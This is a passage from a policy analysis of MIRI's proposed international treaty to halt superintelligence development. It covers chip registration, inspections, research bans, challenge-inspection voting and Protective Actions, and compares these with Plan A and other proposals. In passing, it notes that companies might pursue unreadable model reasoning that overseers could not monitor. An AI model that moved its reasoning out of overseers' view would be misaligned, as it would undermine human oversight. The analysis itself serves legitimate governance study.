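Parties need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale of chips in small stocks, but other paragraphs seem much stricter. Article V requires 14 days' notice of "any planned transfer of AI chips", and the technical body must approve the transfer first. For emergency transfers, the party may notify the technical body as soon as practicable. Article VI allows parties to sell or transfer chips only if the technical body authorises and tracks the transaction, although approval is presumed for sales between members.

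None of these transfer rules has a minimum size. Read literally, they would make a dealer wait two weeks for international approval to sell a single H100. Yet Scher and colleagues write that they decided against formally registering every such sale. A government that ignored small sales could cite their commentary against an accuser who cited the articles. The drafters could avoid this dispute by applying the notice rule only to chips entering, leaving or forming a covered cluster.

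Broken chips stay on the register until the technical body certifies their destruction, and nobody may salvage or resell their parts without permission. Otherwise, an operator could write off 500 chips as faulty, remove them from the register and have them repaired elsewhere. Appendix D suggests that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price to give owners a reason to hand them over.

Inspectors monitor new chips from the factory until they are installed in a declared cluster. This monitoring covers the processors and their high-bandwidth memory, whose production two or three companies dominate. A factory that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. The Executive Council may also cap annual production, so that no country can stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

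Countries outside the agreement could not normally buy chips or the machines that make them. Sales of those machines between members would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a country could otherwise join, build factories and withdraw. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. The main complication is China's growing domestic chip industry, whose factories foreign inspectors would need to enter.

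### Switching off chips that inspectors cannot check

Registration only establishes where the chips are. Article VII also requires each declared cluster to accept continuous on-site checks, which may include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use. The technical body can restrict the connections between chips too. With 2025 methods, training needed much faster connections than inference did, so a data centre with slow connections could run existing models but not train large new ones.

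If the technical body decides that these methods do not give "sufficient assurance", the owner must switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. Doubt therefore counts against the owner, which suits a treaty between rivals. But the agreement has no measure of sufficient assurance, and the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, including those about their own chips. Barnett treats switching off as a last resort because it gives up the economic benefits of existing models.

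Article V makes no exception for military data centres, so a party must declare any that contain covered clusters. Article VII lets the technical body use more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less access at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues recognise that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, even of computers they do not use for AI. If both governments described their largest military sites as too sensitive for inspectors, the register would be less reliable for the sites that each side had most reason to worry about.

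### An honest omission and a concealed cluster

Article V requires a government to submit an accurate register and to ensure that all covered clusters are in declared facilities. Both duties apply regardless of its intentions. If a government submits its register on time and an official finds 24 H100s in a closed university laboratory eight months later, the government is in breach even if nobody knew about them. These strict duties conflict with the "reasonable efforts" standard for loose chips. If a trader secretly combines three small stocks into a covered cluster, a government that took every reasonable precaution has met that standard but still breached another paragraph of Article V.

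Deliberately hiding the 24 chips would break further rules. Article V forbids parties to conceal chips or split up clusters to avoid registration, and Article X forbids deliberate concealment from satellites and other national means of monitoring. The agreement does not assign a heavier penalty for concealment. The Executive Council may respond to any violation with measures ranging from extra monitoring to recommending Protective Actions, the agreement's term for coercive measures up to the use of force.

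The two members of the council could treat an honest mistake lightly, but an official who finds forgotten chips has no guarantee of this and might decide it is safer to say nothing. Both forgotten and deliberately hidden weapons have come to light under the Chemical Weapons Convention. After joining, Albania found a forgotten stockpile from the communist period, declared it in 2003 and destroyed it under international supervision. Libya declared its weapons in 2004 but kept some back, which its new government revealed after Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011. An AI treaty could encourage countries to declare late finds, as Albania did, by allowing a fixed period for correcting the register without penalty. Articles V to VII include no such period.

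### Registers in the other proposals

Aguirre's reporting rules in *Keep the Future Human* concern how people use chips more than who owns them. He sets the reporting level for running a system at 10^18 FLOP per second, which is roughly the full speed of 1,000 H100s and about 63 times MIRI's cluster limit. Inspectors would have far fewer sites to visit, but an owner of 1,000 idle H100s would apparently have nothing to report. Those chips could reach MIRI's training limit in 12 days, though they would need more than 30 years to reach Aguirre's much higher cap.

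Al Ramiah and colleagues' Pause Button would combine tracking of chips and their buyers with licences, production limits and controls inside the chips. This approach relies less on a complete list of chips, because chips could be designed not to work without a valid licence. It would do little about older chips that lack the controls, and Pause Button does not set a cluster size or a deadline comparable to MIRI's.

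Plan A would have the United States and China order chip companies to supply only licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would check compliance. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes registration and inspection requirements for factories, buyers and data centres, and a rule that owners need permission to resell chips. In response to fears about surveillance, it argues that the plan mainly covers specialised chips such as the H100, which it prices at $40,000, so an ordinary phone or laptop would not need a licence. Combining hundreds of weaker chips to replace one H100 would be inefficient, because their memory and connections would slow them down.

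*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, compares two ways to check where registered chips are. Inspectors can visit data centres and count the chips, which governments could start doing at once if they had access. Alternatively, a trusted server can check a chip's location remotely by sending it a message and timing its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away.

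Remote checks would mean fewer visits, but they reveal only a chip's approximate area, and only if the chip responds. Barnett therefore wants new chips to stop working unless their location can be verified. Owners of existing chips could decline to install the necessary software. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring hardware would take two to five years to develop, and think that fitting it to chips already being tracked might take one or two. Until then, a treaty would depend on physical inspection.

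### Whether governments could find the chips

The largest data centres are hard to hide. Each H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues expect satellites to detect the buildings, power lines and waste heat of sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They would also send inspectors to places such as aluminium smelters, whose high power use might disguise a data centre.

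| H100-equivalents | Power for the chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Appendix D's date for monitoring | Scher and colleagues on finding clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kW | 117 days | Day 100 | Possibly quite difficult below this size |
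| 16 | 11 kW | 2 years | Year 2 | Likely to be challenging |

The middle row is the most worrying because a thousand H100s could be used to break the training ban in 12 days. The drafters' timetable allows only ten days to find such a cluster, and they do not know how hard that would be. They assume that governments will have started tracking clusters of this size before the agreement takes effect. Satellites are of little use for finding smaller clusters, because 16 H100s draw only about as much power as a home electric-car charger. Authorities would instead rely on sales records, payments to owners who come forward, whistleblowers and undercover operations against smugglers.

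Some critics consider the 16-chip limit unnecessarily low. The largest training runs have used around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s about a thousand years. But MIRI's agreement bans training at 10^24 FLOP, so that is the relevant comparison. If the limit were 64 H100s, a cluster of that size would still need about six months to reach the ban, and many small laboratories would not have to register. However, more people could also train models above 10^22 FLOP without approval, in under two days. Scher and colleagues lean towards a lower limit and mention that the technical body might reduce it to eight.

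Public information would provide only a small part of a register. Epoch AI's *Coverage* estimates that its database of large clusters held 10 to 20 percent of the world's total by computing power in early 2025. The database included 20 to 37 percent of NVIDIA's H100s, but less than 4 percent of Google's own AI chips and about 2 percent of the NVIDIA chips designed for sale in China. Governments would do much better because they can demand sales records and have intelligence services, though their information about a rival's chips might be nearly as incomplete.

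Smuggling makes sales records less reliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in violation of American export controls by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that restricted NVIDIA chips were still arriving through channels that included universities and routes through Southeast Asia.

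Many of these chips may be in commercial data centres that the Chinese government could easily locate, but the United States would have to decide whether to believe the list. If China registered 290,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, it might have declared them all or left out 1.3 million. Chinese companies would also have to reveal purchases that broke American law, and Articles V to VII include no amnesty for them. An amnesty would be a small concession for a more complete register, though American officials might dislike rewarding the smugglers.

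Plan A estimates that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. According to *Introducing Plan A*, most are in huge data centres, and customer records would lead to the rest. The plan's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world by the start of 2029, so the missing 1.5 percent would be three million. Plan A assumes that a secret project might have 500,000 of them, which is far too few to keep up with open development in the scenario but enough to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 34 minutes. The same register could therefore be good enough for Plan A but inadequate for MIRI's ban.

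Barnett also warns that governments expecting a ban could hurt a treaty's prospects by stockpiling chips in secret before it begins. Once small owners in many countries have large numbers of chips, collecting them may be practically impossible. Barnett proposes that governments limit direct sales to small buyers now and steer them towards renting computing power from large data centres, where inspectors could later find the chips.

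## Which research is forbidden

A complete chip register would show how much computing power a country has, but not how well its researchers can use it. If training methods keep improving, a cluster too small to register could eventually produce a dangerous model. MIRI's agreement therefore restricts research as well as training, and forbids publishing or teaching some of that research. Plan A would instead make almost all AI research public.

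### The case for restricting research

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they defend it because a limit on computation weakens as algorithms improve, so inspectors would eventually have to track down ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. In their view, restricting a fairly small number of researchers now avoids a choice between watching everyone's computer and giving up on the limits.

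A sudden discovery would be worse than steady progress because governments might get no warning. Researchers might also find a method that needs far less computation than deep learning, which is how large neural networks are trained now. Counting chips would then offer little protection. Scher and colleagues think much more efficient methods probably exist, since people learn from far less data than today's models do.

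### The case for publishing it

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to Plan A, proposes that companies do their frontier research in data centres where American and Chinese monitors log the work. Model parameters and some training data would stay inside. Anyone could request the rest, including code and experimental results, and members of the public could buy computing time to run their own tests on frontier models. A limit of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data would make it harder to steal a model. At that rate, transferring a terabyte of parameters would take more than 11 days.

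The main argument for this openness is that it would help governments regulate better. They would have to decide which algorithms are too dangerous to allow, but nearly all the experts with current knowledge work for the companies they would be regulating. Publication would let outsiders check what those experts say.

Making every discovery public immediately would also weaken the motive to race. For example, many researchers want models to keep reasoning in readable text so that people can monitor them. Each company still has a reason to study more powerful but unreadable forms of reasoning, in case a rival develops them first. With immediate disclosure, a company that discovered such a form would lose the ability to monitor its model and gain no lasting lead.

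Full transparency would also let secret projects read the research. Plan A roughly estimates that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak to them. About 47 percent would leak if auditors controlled which reports left the data centres, and 14 percent even if researchers could not leave the site. Plan A accepts the highest figure because it treats poor regulation as a greater danger than secret projects. It also acknowledges that companies might avoid safety tests if they could not hide embarrassing results.

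Under Plan A, the two governments would limit how fast companies improve their algorithms, and *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* adds that regulators would ban "egregiously dangerous research directions". Plan A differs from MIRI's proposal mainly in how much a leak matters. Plan A can tolerate some leaks because it relies on open developers staying well ahead of any secret project. MIRI's proposal relies on small hidden clusters being harmless, and a published algorithm could make them dangerous.

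### MIRI's two lists

Article VIII of the draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists five kinds of restricted research. The November 2025 agreement rewrites the first three and adds protection for applied work.

| Subject | The book's draft | The November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any improvement to frontier methods that would raise capability or efficiency | Improvements to general-purpose training that would "significantly" raise capability toward superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computation needed |
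| Distributed training | All such methods, and any training method optimised for consumer hardware | Methods that would allow superintelligence to be built outside monitored sites, or that are designed to evade the FLOP limits |
| AI other than machine learning | All research | Research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Chip fabrication | Advances in making AI-relevant chips or their components | Same wording |
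| Chip design | Faster or more efficient AI chips | Same wording |
| Applied research | No separate rule | Permitted if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities |

The book's draft covers a great deal of harmless work. For example, a linguist might improve a tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, so that language models can process Swahili more cheaply. This work would be restricted because *Article II* of the draft includes tokeniser methods among those used to create frontier models. A transport engineer's work on a new kind of route planner based on hand-written rules would also be restricted, since the draft defines AI broadly enough to include planning software. Hospitals that want to train a shared model without exchanging patient records would be restricted too, because they would be developing a distributed training method. The November agreement would probably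 not restrict any of this work.

It is also much harder to apply. A test could show whether the linguist's tokeniser improves efficiency, but the agreement sets no numerical threshold for a "significant" gain in capability or a "dramatic" saving in computation. It also requires officials to judge whether a gain leads toward superintelligence, although MIRI itself argues that nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do.

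The word "dramatically" creates a further problem, because much of the progress that MIRI fears comes from small gains. If 23 discoveries each made training 5 percent more efficient, together they would triple its efficiency (1.05^23 ≈ 3.1). The book's draft restricts all of them. Under the November wording, each research team could say that its gain was not dramatic, and a year's normal progress might continue without anyone breaking the rule. A numerical limit on each discovery would not solve this unless someone also counted their combined effect.

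The November agreement's list is also open-ended. Its restricted research "includes" four categories, whereas the book's draft covers research only if it meets one of five conditions. An accuser could therefore cite work outside the four categories if it would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification. One example is research on better ways to run a finished model. The commentary treats such advances as algorithmic progress that the ban should cover, but the listed category covers only training methods.

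The rules on chip research protect the register. More efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, so a secret data centre would be easier to hide, and a new way of making chips might bypass the few factories that inspectors can watch. But the same factories also make processors for phones. A manufacturer could describe a finer production process as research for phones, a rival government could call it an advance in "AI-relevant" chips, and both descriptions could be correct.

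### Controlled work and the whitelist

Both texts divide restricted research into controlled research, which may continue under supervision, and research that nobody may do, which the November agreement calls prohibited. A Research Controls division chooses the class. The ban could therefore be narrower than the book's broad list, because officials could classify the Swahili tokeniser as controlled and let the linguist carry on. The November agreement requires deciding first whether research is restricted and then which class it belongs to.

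Neither text has criteria for the second judgement or a rule for new ideas that officials have not yet classified. Researchers may ask the division where the boundary lies, but the division has no deadline for answering.

The classification determines what people may say as well as what they may investigate. States must monitor controlled research and make it available for review. They must "prevent" prohibited research, so a single student's secret experiment could put a government in breach however strict its laws were. They also may not fund, host, supervise, publish or teach it. To explain why this list is so long, the commentary gives the example of a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments would be responsible for its part.

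The November agreement also adds a whitelist of techniques for training runs above 10^22 FLOP. Unlike the research ban, the whitelist bars developers from using any unlisted technique in these runs, even if nobody has shown it to be dangerous. Inspectors can compare the training code with the list instead of predicting what a technique might lead to.

The whitelist would be the most precise of these rules if its entries were detailed enough. If it named a particular optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training), a developer might change one formula and argue that it was still the same technique. The agreement does not specify when a modification becomes a new method, and it has no procedure for proposing additions to the list. The whitelist doesn't apply below 10^22 FLOP, so a developer could use a forbidden discovery in a small run without any inspector seeing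 the code.

### Research by AI systems

ControlAI's condition of "No AIs improving other AIs" depends on whether an AI does the research, while MIRI's restrictions depend on the research topic. If a person invents a much better training algorithm without using AI, that satisfies ControlAI's condition but falls within MIRI's ban. If a chatbot fixes a minor bug in another model's code, that may violate ControlAI's condition but fall outside MIRI's ban.

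A commenter on the forum post announcing *A Narrow Path* argued that this condition would prevent few dangers that other rules miss, and would be too unpopular. The first point is less convincing if AI systems do much of the research. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence through their own work, which made it easier to let people keep using them. But in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. The models that MIRI would leave in use might then be able to do the research it wants to stop.

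Most of the other proposals restrict research less directly. Miotti and Wasil's thresholds and Aguirre's caps apply to an experiment only when its computation exceeds a limit. Larsen and Dean's cap limits how much capabilities research is done, but not its topics. The plan for MAGIC goes furthest, since it would outlaw advanced AI research everywhere outside the joint laboratory.

### A medical optimiser

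Suppose a hospital laboratory invents an optimiser that halves the computation needed to train a model to find tumours in scans. The book's draft treaty lists optimisers among the frontier methods. The research is restricted if the optimiser would also reduce the computation needed to train large language models, even though the laboratory was interested only in tumours. If it works only on scans, it probably isn't an improvement to frontier methods.

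The November agreement expressly permits research on medical diagnosis, but only if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. Officials would therefore face the same question about language models, and then have to decide whether halving the computation is "dramatic". If efficiency triples each year, halving the computation equals about seven and a half months of ordinary progress, so they could defend either answer.

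The laboratory may not know whether its method works on language models, and training one to find out might itself be restricted research. Medical methods do spread to other uses. In 2015, researchers in Freiburg published U-Net, a network design for outlining cells and other structures in biomedical images, and developers later used it in image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

Neither text forbids the laboratory from publishing or teaching its method unless officials have classified the method as prohibited. If officials prohibit it after publication, readers will already know how it works. Even if officials leave the method unrestricted, no one may use it in a run above 10^22 FLOP until it is on the whitelist.

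### A safety method that raises capability

Some safety research makes models more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model give more of the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the technique partly to make AI systems follow human wishes, and it later helped turn language models into popular chatbots.

The book's draft would restrict a new method of this kind because it improves capability, while the November agreement would restrict it only if the improvement were significant. Neither version of Article VIII makes an exception for safety. The agreement lets officials exempt safety evaluations from the training limits, but that exemption does not clearly cover research into new methods.

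This gap is surprising because the halt is supposed to give researchers time to make AI safe. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions only after the field has a years-long record of solving such problems. Officials could classify the method as controlled, which would allow research on it to continue and be published under supervision. They could also prohibit it, and then other safety researchers could not read about it or learn it in a class. A rule that safety research is controlled unless officials find a specific danger would make the intended result more likely, but it would also give companies a reason to describe ordinary capabilities research as safety work.

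### A theorem with a later use

Mathematical results can become useful in AI long after they are published. Muon, an optimiser that the Chinese company Moonshot adapted to train its Kimi K2 model, relies on a way of calculating with matrices that mathematicians had studied for decades.

The book's draft does not seem to restrict a mathematician who publishes a theorem with no application in mind, since a theorem is not yet an improvement to a training method. An engineer who later uses the theorem to build an optimiser is doing restricted research. The November agreement probably leads to the same result, but its wording is less safe for the mathematician because it restricts research that "would" materially advance toward superintelligence. It does not specify whether officials should judge this by what people knew when the theorem appeared or by what happened later.

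Teaching is harder to settle, because neither draft separates a prohibited method from the general knowledge behind it. If officials prohibit the optimiser, a professor who still teaches the theorem in a linear algebra course is not teaching the optimiser, but a student could work out the missing steps. Both drafts require each state to set up a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. This might help if the mathematician noticed the application before publishing, but it cannot contain a theorem that is already in libraries.

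### How inspectors would check

Scher describes 28 ways to verify a research ban and deliberately leaves open which research to forbid. This makes the catalogue useful for different treaties, but some of the methods cannot work until the forbidden research is defined. For example, an AI system could protect trade secrets by reading a company's code and reporting only whether the company broke the rules. Someone would first have to define a dramatic saving in computation for the system.

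The number of people to watch is fairly small. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Full-time auditors could observe the work at known companies, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear power plants. Researchers could register their plans in advance and submit results for review before publication.

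Scher puts the most trust in intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to uncover secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty might offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families.

A serious weakness of MIRI's draft agreement is that much of the research it is meant to stop could be done in small experiments, on chips that nobody has to declare. Scher cites Barnett's finding that researchers had developed about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s, or with around 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s is half the size of the largest cluster MIRI would leave unregistered, and 10^21 FLOP is a tenth of the computation at which a training run would need approval.

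Scher argues that a secret team would need much more computation to learn which of its discoveries mattered, because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones. If the team used a monitored data centre, inspectors could notice the unfamiliar method in the training code, but they could not if the team had its own large, undeclared one. Scher considers undeclared data centres the hardest problem. The danger grows if AI systems can do the research, because the project would then need chips but very few people who might reveal it.

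The law would deter many people even where inspectors saw nothing. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a threefold gain in efficiency would take 10 to 100 years instead of one. But the people who continued might be unusually capable or have a government's support, and automated research could replace much of the lost labour.

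### Scientific freedom and surveillance

A ban on publishing and teaching would restrict scientists who do not want to build superintelligence. Unclear rules make this worse, because a university may cancel a lawful project to avoid prosecution. Scher and colleagues hope that fields outside AI would hardly notice the restrictions, but the medical optimiser shows how a laboratory could become subject to them by accident.

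Article IX of the book's draft requires each state to punish restricted research harshly enough to deter it, and the November agreement keeps this duty. Scher thinks the penalties could include prison. The commentary on the agreement suggests that governments consider extending the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence.

Governments would also monitor individuals. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposes tracking the employment and whereabouts of people who used to do restricted research or now work in related fields. The November version would still track their employment, but not their whereabouts. American and Chinese officials could also interview these researchers with the researchers' own government present to prevent misconduct, though this would do little to reassure anyone who feared that government.

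MIRI points out that democracies have restricted dangerous knowledge before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. But MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows whether this rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

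MIRI also cites cryptography as a precedent, but it is less encouraging. The United States treated encryption software as a munition until 1996, the year a federal judge ruled that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment. Geneticists accepted limits on some recombinant DNA experiments after the 1975 Asilomar conference, but they did so voluntarily and helped write the rules.

Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could misuse the tracking of researchers. But they argue that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because a private company may build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. They also suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control to prevent abuse.

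This reply is strong if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and a research ban would delay it. It is a much weaker justification for any particular restriction, such as the ban on teaching. The articles on research also lack most of the suggested protections. They require officials to protect confidential information but give researchers no right to appeal a classification.

Séb Krier, who writes on AI policy, makes a related objection to Plan A, that "a cadre of elites" would decide which research is permissible. The plan's defenders answer that the evidence behind each ban would be public, so outsiders could challenge it. MIRI cannot easily give the same answer, because its proposal would make it illegal to conduct or publish the experiments that could show a banned method is harmless.

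## Who decides that a breach has occurred

A limit on training, chips or research can settle a dispute only if someone has the authority to rule that a state has broken it. MIRI's agreement gives this authority to the Executive Council, whose founding members, the United States and China, are also the two states most likely to accuse each other.

An accusation might begin when American satellites photograph a new windowless building beside a hydroelectric dam in western China. The building has rows of rooftop cooling units and a power line that could supply about 15 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s with their servers and cooling. It isn't on China's chip register, and China responds that it is a refrigerated warehouse.

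### From a complaint to a finding

Under Article XI, the United States would notify China of its concern and send copies to the Director-General and the Executive Council. China would have to acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. Scher and colleagues adapted the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for a clarification, and they think even five may be too long. The article does not specify whether the five days run from the notice or from the acknowledgement. It also sets no standard for an adequate answer, so China could meet the deadline with a reply that does not address the concern.

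If the United States is not satisfied with the answer, it can ask the Executive Council to adjudicate. The council may have the Coalition Technical Body gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a settlement. If the council finds a violation, it may require extra monitoring, make China give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
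|---|---|---|
| Notice of a concern | Any party | None |
| Acknowledgement | The accused | 36 hours |
| Clarification | The accused | 5 days |
| Referral to the Executive Council | The accuser | None |
| Decision on a challenge inspection | The Executive Council, by consensus | None |
| Access to the site | The accused | 24 hours after the council calls the inspection |
| Finding and remedies | The Executive Council | None |

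Only the accused faces deadlines, and the council has no date by which it must rule. Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines in the hope that governments would wait for a ruling before using force. If the council approved an inspection as soon as the clarification arrived, inspectors could enter on about the sixth day, by which time 10,000 H100s could have finished five training runs of 10^24 FLOP.

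### Challenge inspections

The accuser can also skip the notice and request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Article X requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities" for such a request. This route would deny the accused five days to move chips or erase records. But the United States and China sit on the council that must approve the request, so either would still learn of a request against it.

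Once the council calls an inspection, the host country has 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, officials from other parties may watch the building and search people and vehicles that leave it. They would have to be nearby already, but 10,000 H100s fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, which would be hard to drive away unnoticed. Staff could, however, erase a model and its training logs before inspectors enter. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that it is hard to tell benign AI activity from dangerous activity. Inspectors would only need to find the chips to confirm this accusation, since an undeclared cluster already breaches Article V.

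Under MIRI's agreement, the accuser and the accused must both approve the inspectors. The technical body keeps lists of approved people for this purpose, but Article X does not stop the accused from rejecting them at the last minute. The Chemical Weapons Convention prevents this by barring a state from removing listed inspectors from the team once the state has received notice of an inspection. MIRI's agreement could adopt the same rule by adding one sentence.

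Article X allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one party's territory. The New START nuclear treaty allowed each side a similar number, 18 a year, though its inspectors visited declared bases. A limit protects a state from harassment and from spying disguised as inspection. But the limit is the same for China as for Luxembourg, and a visit that finds nothing suspicious still counts towards the 20. Suppose a state hides one data centre among 30 similar-looking warehouses. If inspectors chose 20 of the 31 buildings at random, they would miss the data centre about a third of the time. The council can raise the limit only by consensus, so a suspected state with a seat on the council could block an increase.

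### The accused has a veto

A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, and no article requires an accused member to recuse itself. The United States and China can therefore each block an inspection on their own territory or an ally's. Other countries have no such power. The United States and China could, for example, order an inspection in Brazil without Brazil's vote.

The voting rule for findings is less clear. Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions, a term it does not define, and adds that proposed changes fail without consensus. The United States could argue that a ruling on a complaint is reactive, so the consensus rule does not apply. But no other voting rule would then apply, and neither member of a two-member council can outvote the other. MIRI later summarised the rule as "unanimous consensus", without limiting it to "proactive" decisions,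 so the drafters probably meant a finding to need both votes. Adding members would not remove the problem, because each new member would also have a veto.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for MIRI's challenge inspections, has nearly the opposite rule. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. MIRI's council could similarly let an inspection proceed unless both the United States and China object. The annual limit would restrain frivolous requests. States might still not use a better rule, since none requested a challenge inspection in the chemical convention's first 25 years.

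A different voting rule would change the legal consequences of refusing an inspection, but it would not guarantee inspectors entry. Under MIRI's text, China may lawfully vote against an inspection. If the inspection could go ahead without China's vote, turning the inspectors away would itself be a breach, and other states could act on it without having to prove what was at the site. Russia's conduct under the START treaties shows the limits of such a rule. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes how the treaties relied on a commission of American and Russian officials who decided by consensus, and how Russia stopped allowing inspections in 2023. A majority vote is unlikely to have changed that decision.

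### Acting on credible evidence

Article XII lets a single party take Protective Actions without any ruling if there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is pursuing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. These actions include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and destroying AI hardware by military force. MIRI describes them as narrow, targeted operations for when other methods have failed.

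Under the article, a state's action must be necessary and proportionate, must limit harm to civilians and may not serve as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government. Trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first, except in emergencies. The acting state must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. But it decides for itself whether there is an emergency, and the Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards.

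The United States would therefore need China's vote to inspect the warehouse but not to bomb it. Both actions require much the same evidence, "credible information" for an inspection and "credible evidence" for a strike. The agreement defines neither phrase and does not require the accuser to show its evidence to anyone before acting.

The review would probably not resolve the dispute. The United States could veto a finding that its strike was unjustified, and China could veto a finding that the warehouse broke the agreement. Article XII forbids reprisals against Protective Actions that meet its conditions, but China would deny that this strike had met them. Each government could then keep claiming that it had complied and the other had not.

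Governments can mistakenly conclude that a breach has occurred. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, presented satellite photographs to the UN Security Council as evidence of chemical weapons in Iraq. The photographs seemed credible to many governments, although UN inspectors in the country had found no stockpiles. The United States and its allies invaded the next month, and later searches found no stockpiles either.

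Scher and colleagues defend the article by arguing that no agreement can stop a state from taking action it considers necessary for its security. They think an explicit threat will deter cheating better than an unspoken one, and that writing it down allows the agreement to limit it. They cite precedents such as the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. These show that states do use force to stop a weapons programme, but not that other states will accept it as lawful. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

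The agreement could keep the threat of force and still make a mistaken attack less likely. For example, Article XII could require the accuser to request an inspection first, and allow force only if the accused blocked the request or the inspectors found a violation. China would then risk the use of force if it vetoed an inspection, and an honest government could prove its innocence by accepting one. The article would still need an exception for emergencies, because a large hidden site might finish a forbidden run within hours, but a state could abuse that exception too.

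### Why the drafters rely on national intelligence

Article X has the United States and China each verify compliance independently, using their own intelligence services. Scher and colleagues believe that neither government would trust an international body's assurance about the other. They also see no need to give the technical body its own spies and satellites, since fear of superintelligence already gives states a strong reason to watch each other. The arrangement does not interfere with existing intelligence work, and both governments keep most of their independence. It also lets an accuser offer some support for its claim without waiting for the technical body to detect the suspected violation.

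To support the two efforts, the technical body must give both governments everything it receives, unfiltered. This conflicts with its duty to protect informants. If an engineer at the warehouse secretly reports it, one paragraph of Article X requires the technical body to protect the engineer's identity, while another requires it to pass all its information to the United States and China, including the government the engineer has accused. The agreement does not specify which duty prevails. The drafters probably meant the protection to come first, but the uncertainty might deter an engineer from reporting.

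The two leading powers largely judge breaches themselves. Each can block an official finding against itself and can decide on its own evidence that the other has broken the agreement. Smaller states cannot block a finding against themselves or vote on one, but Article XII also lets them act on their own evidence.

Cold War treaties worked in much the same way, and one dispute closely resembles the warehouse case. In 1983 American satellites discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Washington called it a violation of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space. The joint commission for such complaints could not rule against either side. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it. Both governments stayed in the treaty throughout, which supports the drafters'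 view that rivals can manage without a judge. But the dispute lasted six years, and a half-built radar is far less urgent than a data centre that can finish a forbidden run in little more than a day.

### Presuming an aim of superintelligence

Article XII permits Protective Actions only against activities "aimed at" superintelligence. An accuser could hardly prove that aim, because nobody can safely test whether a model could destroy humanity. Weaker tests wouldn't prove it either, since a developer could always say that the model was meant to cure diseases and would never become that capable.

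Article II therefore presumes the aim when a developer exceeds the limits in Article IV without explicit authorisation. Some drug laws make a similar presumption. In Singapore, anyone who possesses more than two grams of heroin is presumed to be trafficking it, so the prosecution doesn't have to prove intent. The defendant can rebut that presumption, but MIRI's text has no procedure for doing so. A hospital that exceeded the limits because it miscounted its FLOP might be unable to escape the presumption by proving that it only wanted to read scans.

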